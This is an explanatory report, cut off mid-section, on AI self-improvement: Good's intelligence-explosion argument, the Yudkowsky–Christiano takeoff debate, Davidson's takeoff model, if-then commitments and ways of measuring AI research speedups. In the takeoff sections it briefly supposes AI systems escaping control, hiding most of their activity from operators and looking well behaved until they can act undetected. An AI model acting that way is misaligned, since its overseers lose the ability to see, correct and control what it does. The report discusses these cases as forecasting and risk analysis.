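# AI self-improvement: from a single trigger to a measured research speedup

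## Self-improvement as a single turning point

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems contribute to the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then contribute more. For decades, writers on the subject pictured one event in which a machine becomes able to improve machines, and progress soon moves beyond its makers' control. On this single-trigger view, the event is recognizable and little self-improvement happens before it. Many researchers and AI companies now talk instead about a rate, meaning how much faster AI research goes with AI's help. Someone deciding in advance when AI developers should slow down or add safeguards can use the event as the signal, if there is going to be one, but with a rate they have to choose how large a speedup calls for action.

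### What goes into AI progress

A developer can make a better AI model in two broad ways. One is to use more computing power, or compute, for training, which adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers until it performs well on a large set of examples. The other is software progress, which means getting more out of the same compute through better algorithms, data and training methods. Effective compute, a common measure of overall AI progress, is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains from software progress. If a company trains with four times the compute it used a year ago, and its methods have become three times as efficient, its effective compute has grown twelvefold.

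Software progress depends on researchers and on experiment compute, the computing power used to test ideas rather than to do final training runs. Testing matters because ideas about training are easy to come up with and many of them fail. A laboratory with no researchers or no spare chips would soon stop learning anything. Researchers disagree about how far extra compute can make up for having fewer researchers, or the reverse.

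AI has been helping at several points in this process for years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, lists examples. In 2016 researchers used AI to find better optimization algorithms for training neural networks, and in 2022 they used it to design a more efficient way of multiplying matrices, an operation that training repeats many times. By 2026 AI was helping to write the code of new AI systems and running experiments to improve them.

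The same paper sets out the feedback in its barest form. Suppose AI can do research as well as people can. Then the amount of AI labor available for research is

L = C × A

where C is the compute devoted to the research and A is the efficiency of the AI software. When the AI researchers raise A, the same chips can do the work of more AI researchers, who can go on to raise A again. A human workforce has no such property: a scientist who finds a better training method does not thereby acquire colleagues.

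### Good's argument

The idea that such a loop would run away is nearly as old as the computer. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early thinking on the subject, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers. He traces the explosion argument to a 1959 text by I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing. The most quoted version comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early and was not meant as a warning.

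His argument takes only a few lines, and it goes like this:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

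Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, as long as it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Steps 2 and 3 follow almost directly from the definition, since a machine that beats everybody at everything also beats them at engineering. Step 1 is a prediction, and Good dated it too early, expecting the machine before 2000. He gave too little support for step 4, because a machine that designs better than people do may still be unable to design something better than itself.

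Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, fills this gap. People designed the first such machine, and it is a better designer than they are, so it can produce a machine more intelligent than any they could produce, including itself. The same reasoning then applies to its successor. Chalmers, a philosopher, also describes three stages: AI, at least as intelligent as an average human; AI+, more intelligent than the most intelligent human; and AI++, as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Most of the doubt concerns the step from AI+ to AI++, which depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

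The thesis could fail if intelligence has an upper limit, if more intelligent systems are not better designers, or if returns diminish. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, a 10 percent gain in one generation yields a 5 percent gain in the next, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Even if this continued forever, the machines would never become more than about 21 percent more intelligent than the one that started the series. There would be no explosion, even though every generation improves on the last, as Good said it would.

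Chalmers makes the argument easier to accept in two other ways. The argument works for any ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, as long as the other abilities people care about rise with it, so it does not require a single quantity called intelligence. The process could also start with a system much less intelligent than a human, if that system were good at making its own successor.

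Good's argument does not establish how fast the explosion would be. Chalmers writes that AI++ will follow "soon after" AI+, but he defines that phrase as within decades. The short timetables come from a separate argument about speed, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff made in 1985 and Eliezer Yudkowsky summarized in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work, and the researchers are themselves programs running on those computers. After machines reach human level, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, at which point speed would be infinite if physics allowed it. Chalmers points out that the two arguments are logically independent. Good's reasoning could still hold if machine intelligence rose over thirty years.

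### From an argument to a threshold

Yudkowsky did the most to develop Good's argument into the idea of a threshold. In the early 2000s he wrote of a "seed AI", a program designed to understand and modify itself, and he expected it to develop in stages. At first it would do no more than an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs more efficient. Later it would take over some of the work while its human programmers supplied the creativity. Beyond a certain point, it could continue improving without programmers. He expected the early stages to be gradual and the large consequences to come after that point.

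The fullest case for a sharp break is in Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008), and it starts from compound interest. Someone who holds a bond and spends the interest gains wealth along a straight line, y = mt, where m is the yearly payment and t is time. Someone who reinvests the interest has wealth that grows in proportion to itself:

dy/dt = my, so that y = e^(mt)

Linear growth becomes exponential when a process's output feeds back into its input. In Yudkowsky's account, human research already produces something like exponential growth, even though the brains doing it stay the same. An AI that improves whatever does the research would add another feedback loop. He expected that either the improvements would fail to produce further improvements and the process would peter out, or it would go "FOOM", his word for a runaway rise within weeks or hours. He thought a smooth, moderate rise was very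 unlikely because it would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

He also said the break would come when an AI understood AI theory as human researchers do, well enough to rewrite the field's standard textbook. Being able to rewrite its own source code would not be enough.

One reader objected in the comments that m can take any value, so the equation doesn't separate fast growth from slow and means little until somebody estimates m. The objection is right about the equation, since growth of 5 percent a year and growth of 500 percent a year follow the same kind of curve. Yudkowsky's case for a break therefore has to rest on his other arguments. These include the apparent jump in ability between chimpanzees and humans, and the chance that an AI might suddenly gain far more computing power, which he compared to piling up uranium until a chain reaction sustains itself. He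 doubted that any mathematics could predict the course of such a process and made only qualitative predictions, which described an event to watch for but gave researchers nothing to measure before it happened.

### Why it looked like an alarm

An event of this kind seems well suited to an alarm. Until it happens, people do AI research using tools, but afterwards it may be too late to intervene. A laboratory would almost certainly notice a machine doing the work of its research staff. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that their organization, the Singularity Institute, did not know exactly when the intelligence explosion would occur, wording that suggests the event will have a date. It might even begin with a decision. The Future of Life Institute argues in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* that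 an explosion becomes far more probable if companies choose to automate AI research, and outsiders can ask a company whether it has made that choice.

Another reader of *Hard Takeoff* found some comfort in this. He wrote that the world might get years or decades of warning if runaway self-improvement cannot begin until an AI can rewrite a textbook.

People who hold the threshold view today are less hopeful that a threshold would give warning. *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of primates, whose brains crossed a critical threshold that an outside observer would not have seen them cross. Engineers cannot predict a new AI system's specific abilities before they run it. A companion page, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, suggests that AI might lack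 only one or two things, such as long-term memory, and jump in ability once somebody supplies them. If that is right, AI could cross a real threshold and the people closest to it might learn of it late. A threshold can serve as a warning only if someone can see it coming or at least see it happen, and Good's argument gives no reason to expect either.

### Three events under one name

A more basic difficulty is that people who say self-improvement is about to begin do not all mean the same event. In September 2026, ABC News ran the headline *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* and added that leading laboratories called the scenario near. "Improve autonomously" could mean at least three things, all of which appear in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), a sceptical article published that November.

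One possible turning point is when AI writes the code for its successor. By this test, AI has probably already passed it. Salvaggio cites a May 2026 statement from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that Claude had written 80 percent of the code the company merged into its software. But writing code is only part of research. Someone still has to decide which questions are worth an experiment and notice when the answer means starting again.

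Full automation would mean that AI could do all the work of AI research without human researchers. Salvaggio describes a study from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents, models that act on their own over many steps, received research questions from papers that human scientists had submitted to a leading conference but not yet published. The scientists then graded the agents' work. The agents could handle the engineering but could not recognize that an approach had failed and that they should abandon it. On that evidence, full automation had not arrived by mid-2026, at least with the models in the study, though the field can change a lot in a few months.

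The turning point might instead be when AI outperforms every human researcher. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted in November 2026 that AI as good as the best humans at AI research was "a couple of months away". Good's definition is stricter, since his machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, not only AI research.

These events need not come in a fixed order or close together. A hundred thousand copies of an average AI researcher might do all of a laboratory's work even if none of them matched its best scientist. A system that outperforms every scientist might still work alongside human staff for years, because the company wants people to approve the experiments or because the AI is bad at some dull but necessary task. A warning triggered by AI writing code would already have gone off, while one triggered by full automation might still not have gone off after AI had overtaken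 the best researchers.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* avoids the ambiguity by defining recursive self-improvement very broadly. The term covers every stage from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, including cases where AI only speeds up progress by some multiple or where the gains soon fizzle out. This report uses the same definition. Under it, however, recursive self-improvement was under way by 2016, so its start alone cannot serve as a warning.

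### A rate in place of an event

The alternative is to estimate the progress multiplier, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up AI progress compared with humans working without it. The multiplier can refer to software progress alone or to overall progress, and the two can differ considerably. When AI saves researchers only an occasional hour, the multiplier is just above 1. At 1.1, a year of work produces as much progress as a little over thirteen months without AI, and at 2 it produces as much as two years. On this view, full automation is a late stage of a process already under way. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued for a similarly gradual view in response to Yudkowsky, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates how steady progress can look sudden to people using a poor measure.

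Governments and companies have taken an interest in if-then commitments, which are promises made in advance to take a stated action if a stated condition comes true. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the usual form: if an AI model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place. Karnofsky (2024), writing for the same think tank, includes a promise to delay deployment if necessary, and calls the capabilities that activate the promise "tripwire capabilities". The broader term "alarm point" covers any value or event, fixed in advance, at which an if-then commitment takes effect. If self-improvement has a single trigger, that trigger is the obvious alarm point. A multiplier has no obvious alarm point, because conditions at 1.9 are little different from conditions at 2.1, but a company can still choose a value. Anthropic set a threshold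 at a twofold acceleration, and said in November 2026 that it had met that threshold.

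## The slow-takeoff argument for a gradual rise

A chosen value of the multiplier works as an alarm only if the multiplier rises slowly enough for people to track it. How fast it will rise is part of a long dispute about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from being somewhat useful to being far more capable than people. People who expect a slow takeoff think AI will speed up research a little, then a lot, with no single crossing point. They also think the world will be changing fast before anyone builds a superintelligent machine.

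### Hanson's objection from economics

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about whether one AI project could race ahead of everybody else. They later published the exchange as a book, which opens with an imaginary investment pitch. Hanson notes that companies use tools to make tools. If tools of type A help people improve type B, B helps them improve C, and C helps them improve A, the cycle feeds on itself. The economy is full of such cycles, and they contribute to ordinary growth. Hanson then imagines a company called UberTool, which tells investors that it has found an unusually good cycle and will dominate the world economy after a few years of secret work. He asks what an investor would have to believe before putting money into it.

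The pitch has the same feedback loop as Good's argument, yet hardly anybody would fund it, which is a problem for the argument. A loop can only break away if it improves faster than everything outside it, and the firms outside trade with each other and copy what works. Hanson later argued in *Foom Debate, Again* that the growth economists study is the closest match to the broad gain in ability that people imagine for AI. Anyone forecasting an explosion should therefore begin with what economists have found to raise or lower growth.

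Yudkowsky thinks events have counted against Hanson's view. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the record of a long online discussion, he points to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading human player at the board game Go, and to GPT-3, a language model that could do many kinds of tasks it wasn't built for. GPT-3 is evidence against a future of many separate tools, each good at one job. It is weaker evidence that progress will be abrupt, since a general system can still improve steadily from one version to the next.

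### Christiano's test

Christiano argued for the gradual view in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) and proposed a test for it. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, and a one-year doubling means 100 percent. The world economy normally grows by 3 or 4 percent a year and doubles in about two decades. A "slow" takeoff therefore involves several years of growth at roughly five times the usual rate, followed by even faster growth.

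The word "slow" is misleading, and "continuous" is closer to what Christiano means, because a continuous rise can still be steep. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of Mount Everest, where every spot is only slightly higher or lower than the spot a millimetre away, but the slopes are too steep to ski down safely.

Christiano argued that a worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so the worse version comes first. A slightly worse version of a transformative AI would have almost as big an impact, so the world will be changing rapidly before the transformative AI arrives. He thought this reasoning had a great historical track record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

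Yudkowsky accepts that worse versions of a technology come first. He notes that an hour before the first nuclear pile became critical, there was a pile that was almost critical. But he denies that the worse version must have nearly as much effect. He says no earlier company had 95 percent of Amazon's ideas and a tenth of its market value, and no cryptocurrency did a tenth of Bitcoin's business a year before Bitcoin. These two examples are weaker than they look, because each involves a winner in a market where customers flock to the leader. Online retail as a whole grew over many years. Yudkowsky partly concedes this when he says that whole industries sometimes make money on the way to their greatest achievement.

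Yudkowsky has a better objection to the four-year test. He expects the economy to grow at its usual rate until an AI escapes control, because regulation holds back housing, medicine and transport more than a lack of ingenuity does. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, and getting permission to sell it takes most of the remaining time. Christiano replies that the early growth would come in factories, chips, solar panels and data centers. But even if Christiano is right, world output is a poor measure of self-improvement. AI could double the pace of research inside a few companies while the rest of the economy hardly changed, and the takeoff would then fail the test even without a sudden jump in AI progress.

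### What chimpanzees show

Christiano thinks the best argument for a fast takeoff is the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. The two species have very similar brains, yet chimpanzees have far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the planet. If an almost-finished AI were like a chimpanzee, it would be nearly useless, but the next version might transform the world.

He answers that evolution favored whatever helped individuals reproduce, not what would make chimpanzees useful, and the ability of human groups to do science came as a side effect. A quantity can jump when nobody is optimizing it. AI developers do optimize for usefulness, so if a general kind of reasoning helps, they will adopt it as soon as a crude form works, even if it is somewhat slower or more expensive.

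Yudkowsky replies that evolution's aims are irrelevant. A modest change to an ape's brain produced an animal that can use the same brain to chip stone axes and build nuclear plants, so such changes exist and a laboratory might find one. This is a good argument that a jump is possible. How likely a jump is depends on what the change was, and the two disagree about the biology.

In another discussion the same month, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, discussed brain size. Christiano guessed that humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in having more neurons, which would make human intelligence a product of steady scaling. Yudkowsky thought the difference lay mainly in better algorithms. He argued that if size were enough, another animal should have reached human-level intelligence first, since elephants have brains three or four times as heavy as ours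 and large dinosaurs could have supported big brains more easily than apes could. Cotra objected that elephants have fewer synapses and asked for a calculation of how long evolution ought to have taken. Yudkowsky didn't have one ready, though he had earlier used the evolutionary record in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* to argue about the returns on improving a mind.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* asks instead whether human progress would have been less abrupt if evolution had been selecting for culture all along. The answer may depend on whether simple changes would make chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, though at least one reader of the post was confused about whether it does. The jump from chimpanzees to humans is a single example, and there is no agreement about its cause, so it is weak evidence for a similar jump in AI, though enough to keep the possibility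 in mind.

### The missing ingredient

A system might also fail to work until somebody adds one part. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that starts working only after its builders hear about batch normalization, a technique that makes neural networks easier to train. Christiano agrees that this happens all the time to individual projects, but he doesn't expect it to happen to the best systems in a field, because their developers have already made the easy improvements.

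Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's who joined a later discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, questioned how far past experience can settle this. He argued that either there is a reachable algorithm that does scientific reasoning as well as people do without enormous computing power, or there isn't, and that the small effects of most past innovations are not obviously evidence about which is true.

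They examined the case of Go most closely. Christiano estimated that Go programs had improved by about one "stone", a unit of playing strength, each year since 1980. The first strong version of AlphaGo was four or five stones better than the best programs of four years earlier, which is close to the trend. A later version was about 3,200 points above the 2012 programs on the Elo scale, a rating system for players. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, so this was sixteen years of progress in about five. Christiano first put the system about five years ahead of the trend and then, after working through the figures, about ten. He also said that if AI improving AI went the way Go did, it would happen extremely fast.

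He doesn't think it will, because only a few individual programmers and small teams had worked on Go before a large company put serious money into it. Where many well-funded groups compete, he expects each to be only slightly ahead of the next. Yudkowsky answers that important inventions often come from thinly funded parts of big fields, as the Wright brothers' airplane did. Somebody might spend a billion dollars on the path that leads to powerful AI before anyone else has spent a hundred million on it.

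A steady rise in the multiplier depends on a crowded field as well as on the technology. Christiano says his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if research spending jumped from a historical total of $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year.

### Thresholds inside a smooth process

*Takeoff speeds* argues in one sentence that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. In reply, Yudkowsky puts numbers on his earlier comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, in which each generation of neutrons is some multiple of the last. After 10,000 generations, a multiple of 0.999 leaves about one neutron in 22,000, while a multiple of 1.001 produces about 22,000 times as many as at the start. A tiny change in the design can therefore determine whether the reaction dies out or runs away.

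But the two reactions look much alike at first. After a hundred generations, one has shrunk by about 10 percent and the other has grown by about as much. A chain reaction can seem instantaneous because its generations are so short, whereas a new generation of AI models has to be designed, trained and tested. AI research could have a real threshold, depending on how much each improvement helps with the next, and the first months beyond it could still be undramatic.

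Christiano suggests stating the disagreement in terms of how long an AI system would take to run away without human help. He thinks this time falls along a smooth curve and guesses that it halves each year. He and Yudkowsky agree that a system needing two years would come before one needing two hours, but they disagree about whether it would come more than two years before. If it doesn't, the faster system overtakes it, and the slower one gives very little warning. If the time halves each year, the gap would be about thirteen years, so the slower system would have run away long before anybody built the faster one.

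Cotra then identified where Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree. Today's AI, left alone, might never take off, so at some point the time it would need has to fall from infinity to a finite number. Yudkowsky expects that time to be short as soon as it becomes finite, while Christiano expects it to start long and keep falling. Neither had data on this in 2021.

Some abrupt effects would not show up in research speed. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that could hide 95 percent of what it was doing from its operators. It would do nothing suspicious because it would expect to be caught. A slightly better system, confident that it could hide everything, might act. Behavior would have changed suddenly even though abilities had risen smoothly, and the progress multiplier could be almost the same before and after the change.

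### A forecast made in advance

The two men struggled to find anything they would predict differently before the final stage of AI development, but they did disagree about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In 2021 Yudkowsky gave at least a 16 percent chance that AI would be able to win a gold medal by the end of 2025, and Christiano gave about 8 percent. Christiano also gave a 4 percent chance, which he restated in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any contest from 2022 to 2025.

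In the summer of 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) found that the five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. The result favors Yudkowsky by a factor of about two, the ratio of the probabilities the two had given it. It shows that progress was faster than Christiano expected, but not that it was sudden. Christiano had also said that if an AI did win gold, he would give only about a 20 percent chance to a perfect score, and he suspected that Yudkowsky would put more weight on a leap straight past human level. Christiano did better on that question, since neither system solved all six problems.

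### Davidson's model of partial automation

These arguments leave open how long a gradual takeoff would last. In 2023, Tom Davidson, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, built a model to estimate this. Christiano, Yudkowsky and many others commented on his *Takeoff speeds report*, and the research group Epoch turned the model into software that readers could run with their own assumptions.

Davidson measures takeoff from the point at which AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to the point at which it could automate all of them. Its length depends on how much more effective compute is needed to reach the second point than the first, and on how fast effective compute grows in between. If the gap is a thousandfold and effective compute grows tenfold a year, takeoff lasts three years. If AI's help makes that growth twice as fast on average,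 takeoff lasts eighteen months.

In the model, that help arrives gradually. As AI becomes able to do a larger share of research, it adds to human work on chips and software. Both improve faster, which makes the next share of tasks easier to automate. Research is already speeding up before AI can do 20 percent of tasks, and people keep doing the rest until it can do 100 percent, so the model has no trigger at either point.

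*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* gives Davidson's own probabilities, on the assumption that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100. They depend a good deal on which tasks he counts:

| Time from 20% to 100% | Cognitive tasks in the world economy | AI research and development |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | about 25% | about 10% |
| Under 3 years | about 50% | about 30% |
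| Under 10 years | about 80% | about 70% |

Davidson also gives about a 10 percent chance to a takeoff of under three months in the wider economy, and calls that figure especially shaky. Takeoff in AI research looks slower because it is measured from an earlier point. He expects AI to automate its own field first, so by the time it can do a fifth of the economy's cognitive work, it can already do more than a fifth of AI research, and progress is faster.

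The model is a good answer to people who think a gradual rise must be slow. It does little to answer Yudkowsky, because it assumes that ability rises steadily with effective compute, and that assumption would fail if an ingredient were missing. The numbers are also Davidson's judgments, informed by the model but not produced by it alone.

A three-year takeoff of this kind could easily fail Christiano's four-year test, since AI might go from doing a fifth of cognitive work to doing all of it before the economy had time to double. Christiano's own estimates seem to have moved toward a fast takeoff. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reported that he gave it about one chance in three. A later comment under *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, apparently his, raises this to 40 or 50 percent. But nearly all of that probability lies close to the boundary between slow and fast,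 and the comment puts less than 10 percent on a jump out of nowhere. On those numbers, he had become more sure that AI would advance continuously, though less sure that there would be years of economic warning.

### Earlier evidence, and no obvious moment to act

In the 2021 discussion, Christiano described a stage at which AI makes people and AI together twice as good at advancing AI. Yudkowsky asked whether an old-fashioned algorithm that improved chip layouts would qualify if it let researchers finish a paper in one month instead of two. Christiano said the whole field had to move twice as fast, with all the bottlenecks that occur in practice. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure this and asked what would go on the vertical axis of a graph. Christiano suggested the falling amount of compute needed for a fixed task, or the quality of what a fixed budget produces. Yudkowsky thought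 the first would be cool to measure but not obviously relevant to anything important.

If research speed can be measured, a gradual rise would produce years of evidence. Suppose human researchers keep a constant pace, AI's contribution adds to theirs, and that contribution doubles every year. When AI contributes a tenth as much as the humans, the speed multiplier is 1.1. A little over three years later, AI contributes as much as they do, and the multiplier reaches 2. A company that kept records would see the rise long before AI could do the research without people.

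Even with a gradual rise, society might still do nothing. Yudkowsky compares this to Covid, which arrived in fairly predictable waves while regulators kept to their usual pace and rich countries stopped building vaccine factories once they had most of their own doses. He also expects some early signs to look like good news. An AI that has begun to understand which actions its operators would object to, and avoids them, will at first seem well behaved. A gradual rise also lacks the single event that a trigger would have given people to argue about, and each step gives a laboratory another successful product to protect.

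The rise also leaves less time to respond as it goes on. In the fastest takeoff Christiano found plausible, AI output doubles once a year until AI overtakes the human researchers. The next doubling takes six months, and each one after that takes half as long as the last, as in Solomonoff's argument. Christiano thought this rather unlikely, because it assumes that AI can fully substitute for people and has had no physical effect on the economy beforehand. If it happened, an alarm set at twice the old pace would leave a year before the series of doublings reached its limit, and one set at four times the old pace would leave six months.

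## What a research speedup multiplier measures

An alarm set at "twice the old pace" is useful only if people agree on what has to go twice as fast. They use the word "speedup" for at least four quantities, which can take four different values in one company on the same day:

| Quantity | What it compares, with AI and without it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved on a task | Hours needed for one piece of work | 8x |
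| Labor uplift | Researchers' effective work | 2.8x |
| Software progress multiplier | Pace of improvement in algorithms, data and training methods | 1.8x |
| Overall progress multiplier | Pace of growth in effective compute | 1.5x |

In this example, researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI has made coding eight times faster and changed nothing else. The number falls at every step because each quantity includes something else that AI has not sped up: the rest of the researchers' job, then the supply of chips for experiments, then the growth of training compute. Two employees could therefore both be right if one said that AI makes the work go eight times faster and the other said that it makes progress one and a half times faster.

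### From task time to labor uplift

Computer designers use Amdahl's law to work out how much one faster part speeds up a whole machine, and the same rule applies to a job. Suppose a share p of the work goes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before. Work that used to fill one day now takes (1 − p) days for the unchanged part and p/s days for the faster part. The total speedup is therefore

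1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If coding is half the job and goes eight times faster, the overall speedup is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/8), or about 1.8. Even if coding took no time, the speedup would be only 2, because the other half of the job would still take as long as before.

People can easily overstate p. If AI writes 90 percent of a company's code but coding was only half the job, p is at most 0.45, which limits the speedup to about 1.8 rather than the 10 that p = 0.9 would allow. People can also easily apply s too widely. METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies the abilities and risks of AI systems, gives the example of translation. AI might translate a particular paragraph five times faster, but people choose which paragraphs to give it, so the saving probably does not extend to all of a translator's work.

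Amdahl's law gives 1.8 for the coding example, while the table gives a labor uplift of 2.8. The law applies to a fixed mix of tasks, but in practice people do more of whatever has become faster to do. METR gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a program), each taking an hour. If AI halves the time for a pull request and the engineer still splits the day evenly between the two kinds of work, the engineer finishes four documents and eight pull requests.

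With AI, the old day's work would take six hours instead of eight, a speedup of 1.33, which matches Amdahl's law. The new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, a speedup of 1.5. The gain in value is between these two figures. If value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it has risen by a factor of 1.41.

The three figures fall in the same order for anyone who divides their time well. The time saving on old tasks understates the gain in value because it leaves out the benefit of switching to work that AI has sped up. The time saving on new tasks overstates it because it includes work that was not worth doing when it took longer. The gap widens quickly as AI improves. If pull requests in METR's example become five times faster instead of twice as fast, the saving on old tasks is 1.67, the gain in value is 2.24, and the saving on new tasks is 3.

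Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, prove these inequalities and describe an extreme case, the "Cadillac task", which people do only because AI has made it quick. One of the two began building personal apps once an AI coding tool could produce a working app in one go. Each app would once have taken him months and now took minutes. But he had done almost none of this kind of programming before, which suggests the apps were never worth much to him. With enough tasks like these, time saved can overstate the gain in value by any factor. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median answer was 3x for speed but 1.4x to 2x for value.

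Labor uplift should track value. How far value rises depends on how well one kind of work can stand in for another, which economists call the elasticity of substitution, σ. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, uses a formula that covers the whole range:

labor uplift = [p × s^(σ−1) + (1 − p)]^(1/(σ−1))

When σ is 0, extra code is useless without extra work of other kinds, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, the formula approaches s^p, which is 2.8 for the coding example. When σ is 2, the formula gives 4.5. A coding speedup of 8 could therefore mean a labor uplift from 1.8 to 4.5, or perhaps higher.

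Kwa found that estimates of labor uplift depend much less on how well code substitutes for other work if one starts from how much code people produce. Suppose researchers produce eight times as much code as before. If code is a poor substitute (σ = 0.5), they will have shifted much of their time to other work, so AI must have made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive. If it is a good substitute (σ = 2), they will have spent most of their time coding, so each hour only needs to be about five times as productive. Labor uplift is 2.75 in the first case and 2.91 in the second. The method assumes that people divide their time sensibly and that a line of code is worth as much as before. Anthropic reported an eightfold increase of this kind in *When AI builds itself*, but said it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

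### Faster researchers and more researchers

Labor uplift has two common definitions, which AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt separates in Redwood Research's April 2026 post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Serial labor acceleration is the X at which a company would be equally happy to keep AI assistance or to give it all up and have its staff do everything X times faster, including meetings and thinking. Parallel labor acceleration is defined the same way, except that the company gets X times as many people with the same range of skills instead of faster staff.

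A serial acceleration of 10 is worth much more than a parallel acceleration of 10. Some research steps must happen in order, and extra staff can't interpret an experiment's results before the experiment has been designed. New colleagues also need managing, and some of them will have the same ideas. If each doubling of staff raised effective labor by only 50%, ten times as many people would do only about 3.8 times as much work, since a tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings and 1.5^3.3 ≈ 3.8. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a serial uplift of 10 as a "time warp bubble" in which researchers live through ten days for each day outside. She doubts that Anthropic could have matched this effect by hiring, however many people it added.

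The distinction between parallel labor and serial uplift matters for AI because people naturally count AI labor in copies. AI labor is also measured this way in the formula L = C × A, where it depends on compute and software efficiency. A company that runs ten times as many AI agents has more parallel labor, but its serial uplift may have barely changed. Employees may not reliably distinguish the two. METR asked survey respondents how many copies of themselves their team would need to replace AI, and how long the same work would have taken without it. The number of copies was not clearly larger than the speedup implied by the second answer, although it should have been.

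### From labor to software progress

Researchers who think and type four times as fast still share the same chips. If an experiment needs a thousand chips for a week, it needs them for a week whoever designed it, and ideas begin to queue. Greenblatt represents this with a Cobb-Douglas function, a formula economists often use for output that depends on two inputs:

software progress = labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

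Each term is a multiple of what the company would have without AI, and labor means serial labor. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace. Raising labor alone by 1 percent raises the pace by about 0.55 percent.

Greenblatt works out what a labor uplift of 4 would mean, because Anthropic had reported a productivity gain of that size from a staff survey about its model Claude Mythos Preview. With compute fixed, a labor uplift of 4 gives 4^0.55, or about 2.1 times the software progress. The limit on compute therefore cancels nearly half of the increase in labor, measured in doublings. He thought the true serial uplift was much lower than 4, around 1.55.

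### From software progress to overall progress

Software is only part of what makes AI better, because effective compute also grows when companies use more chips for training. Suppose effective compute triples three times in a year, twice because of software and once because of extra training compute. Software then accounts for two thirds of overall progress, which matches Greenblatt's estimate. If software progress doubles in pace, it contributes four triplings while training compute still contributes one. The total is five triplings a year instead of three, so overall progress is 1.67 times as fast.

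In general, if w is software's share of progress at the old pace,

overall multiplier = w × software multiplier + (1 − w)

A labor uplift of 4 therefore gives (2/3 × 2.14) + 1/3, or about 1.76. Greenblatt gives 1.75 after rounding.

The calculation also works in reverse, giving the labor uplift needed for a chosen speedup. Doubling overall progress requires six triplings in the year. Training compute supplies one, so software must supply five, which is 2.5 times its old pace. That takes a labor uplift of 2.5^(1/0.55), or about 5.3. Cotra reaches a similar result by a slightly different route. She estimates that the software multiplier must be about 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speedup are uncertain. She squares this range because she gives labor and compute equal exponents, which yields a labor uplift of 4 to 9.

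Kwa gets a lower figure, 3.5, because he leaves out the last step, which converts software progress into overall progress. In Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 3.5 doubles the speed of software progress, but overall progress is only 1.67 times as fast if training compute keeps growing at its old rate. Anthropic's threshold concerns overall progress, so 5.3 is the better comparison.

A company can also double its overall progress with no help from AI. In the example, it could buy enough chips to triple its training compute four times in the year instead of once. Software would still contribute two triplings, for a total of six, so the software progress multiplier would be 1.

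### What the exponents assume

Greenblatt's exponents are his own judgment. He considers 0.3 or 0.7 for labor somewhat plausible, and the choice makes a large difference, as the same calculation shows when software is two thirds of progress:

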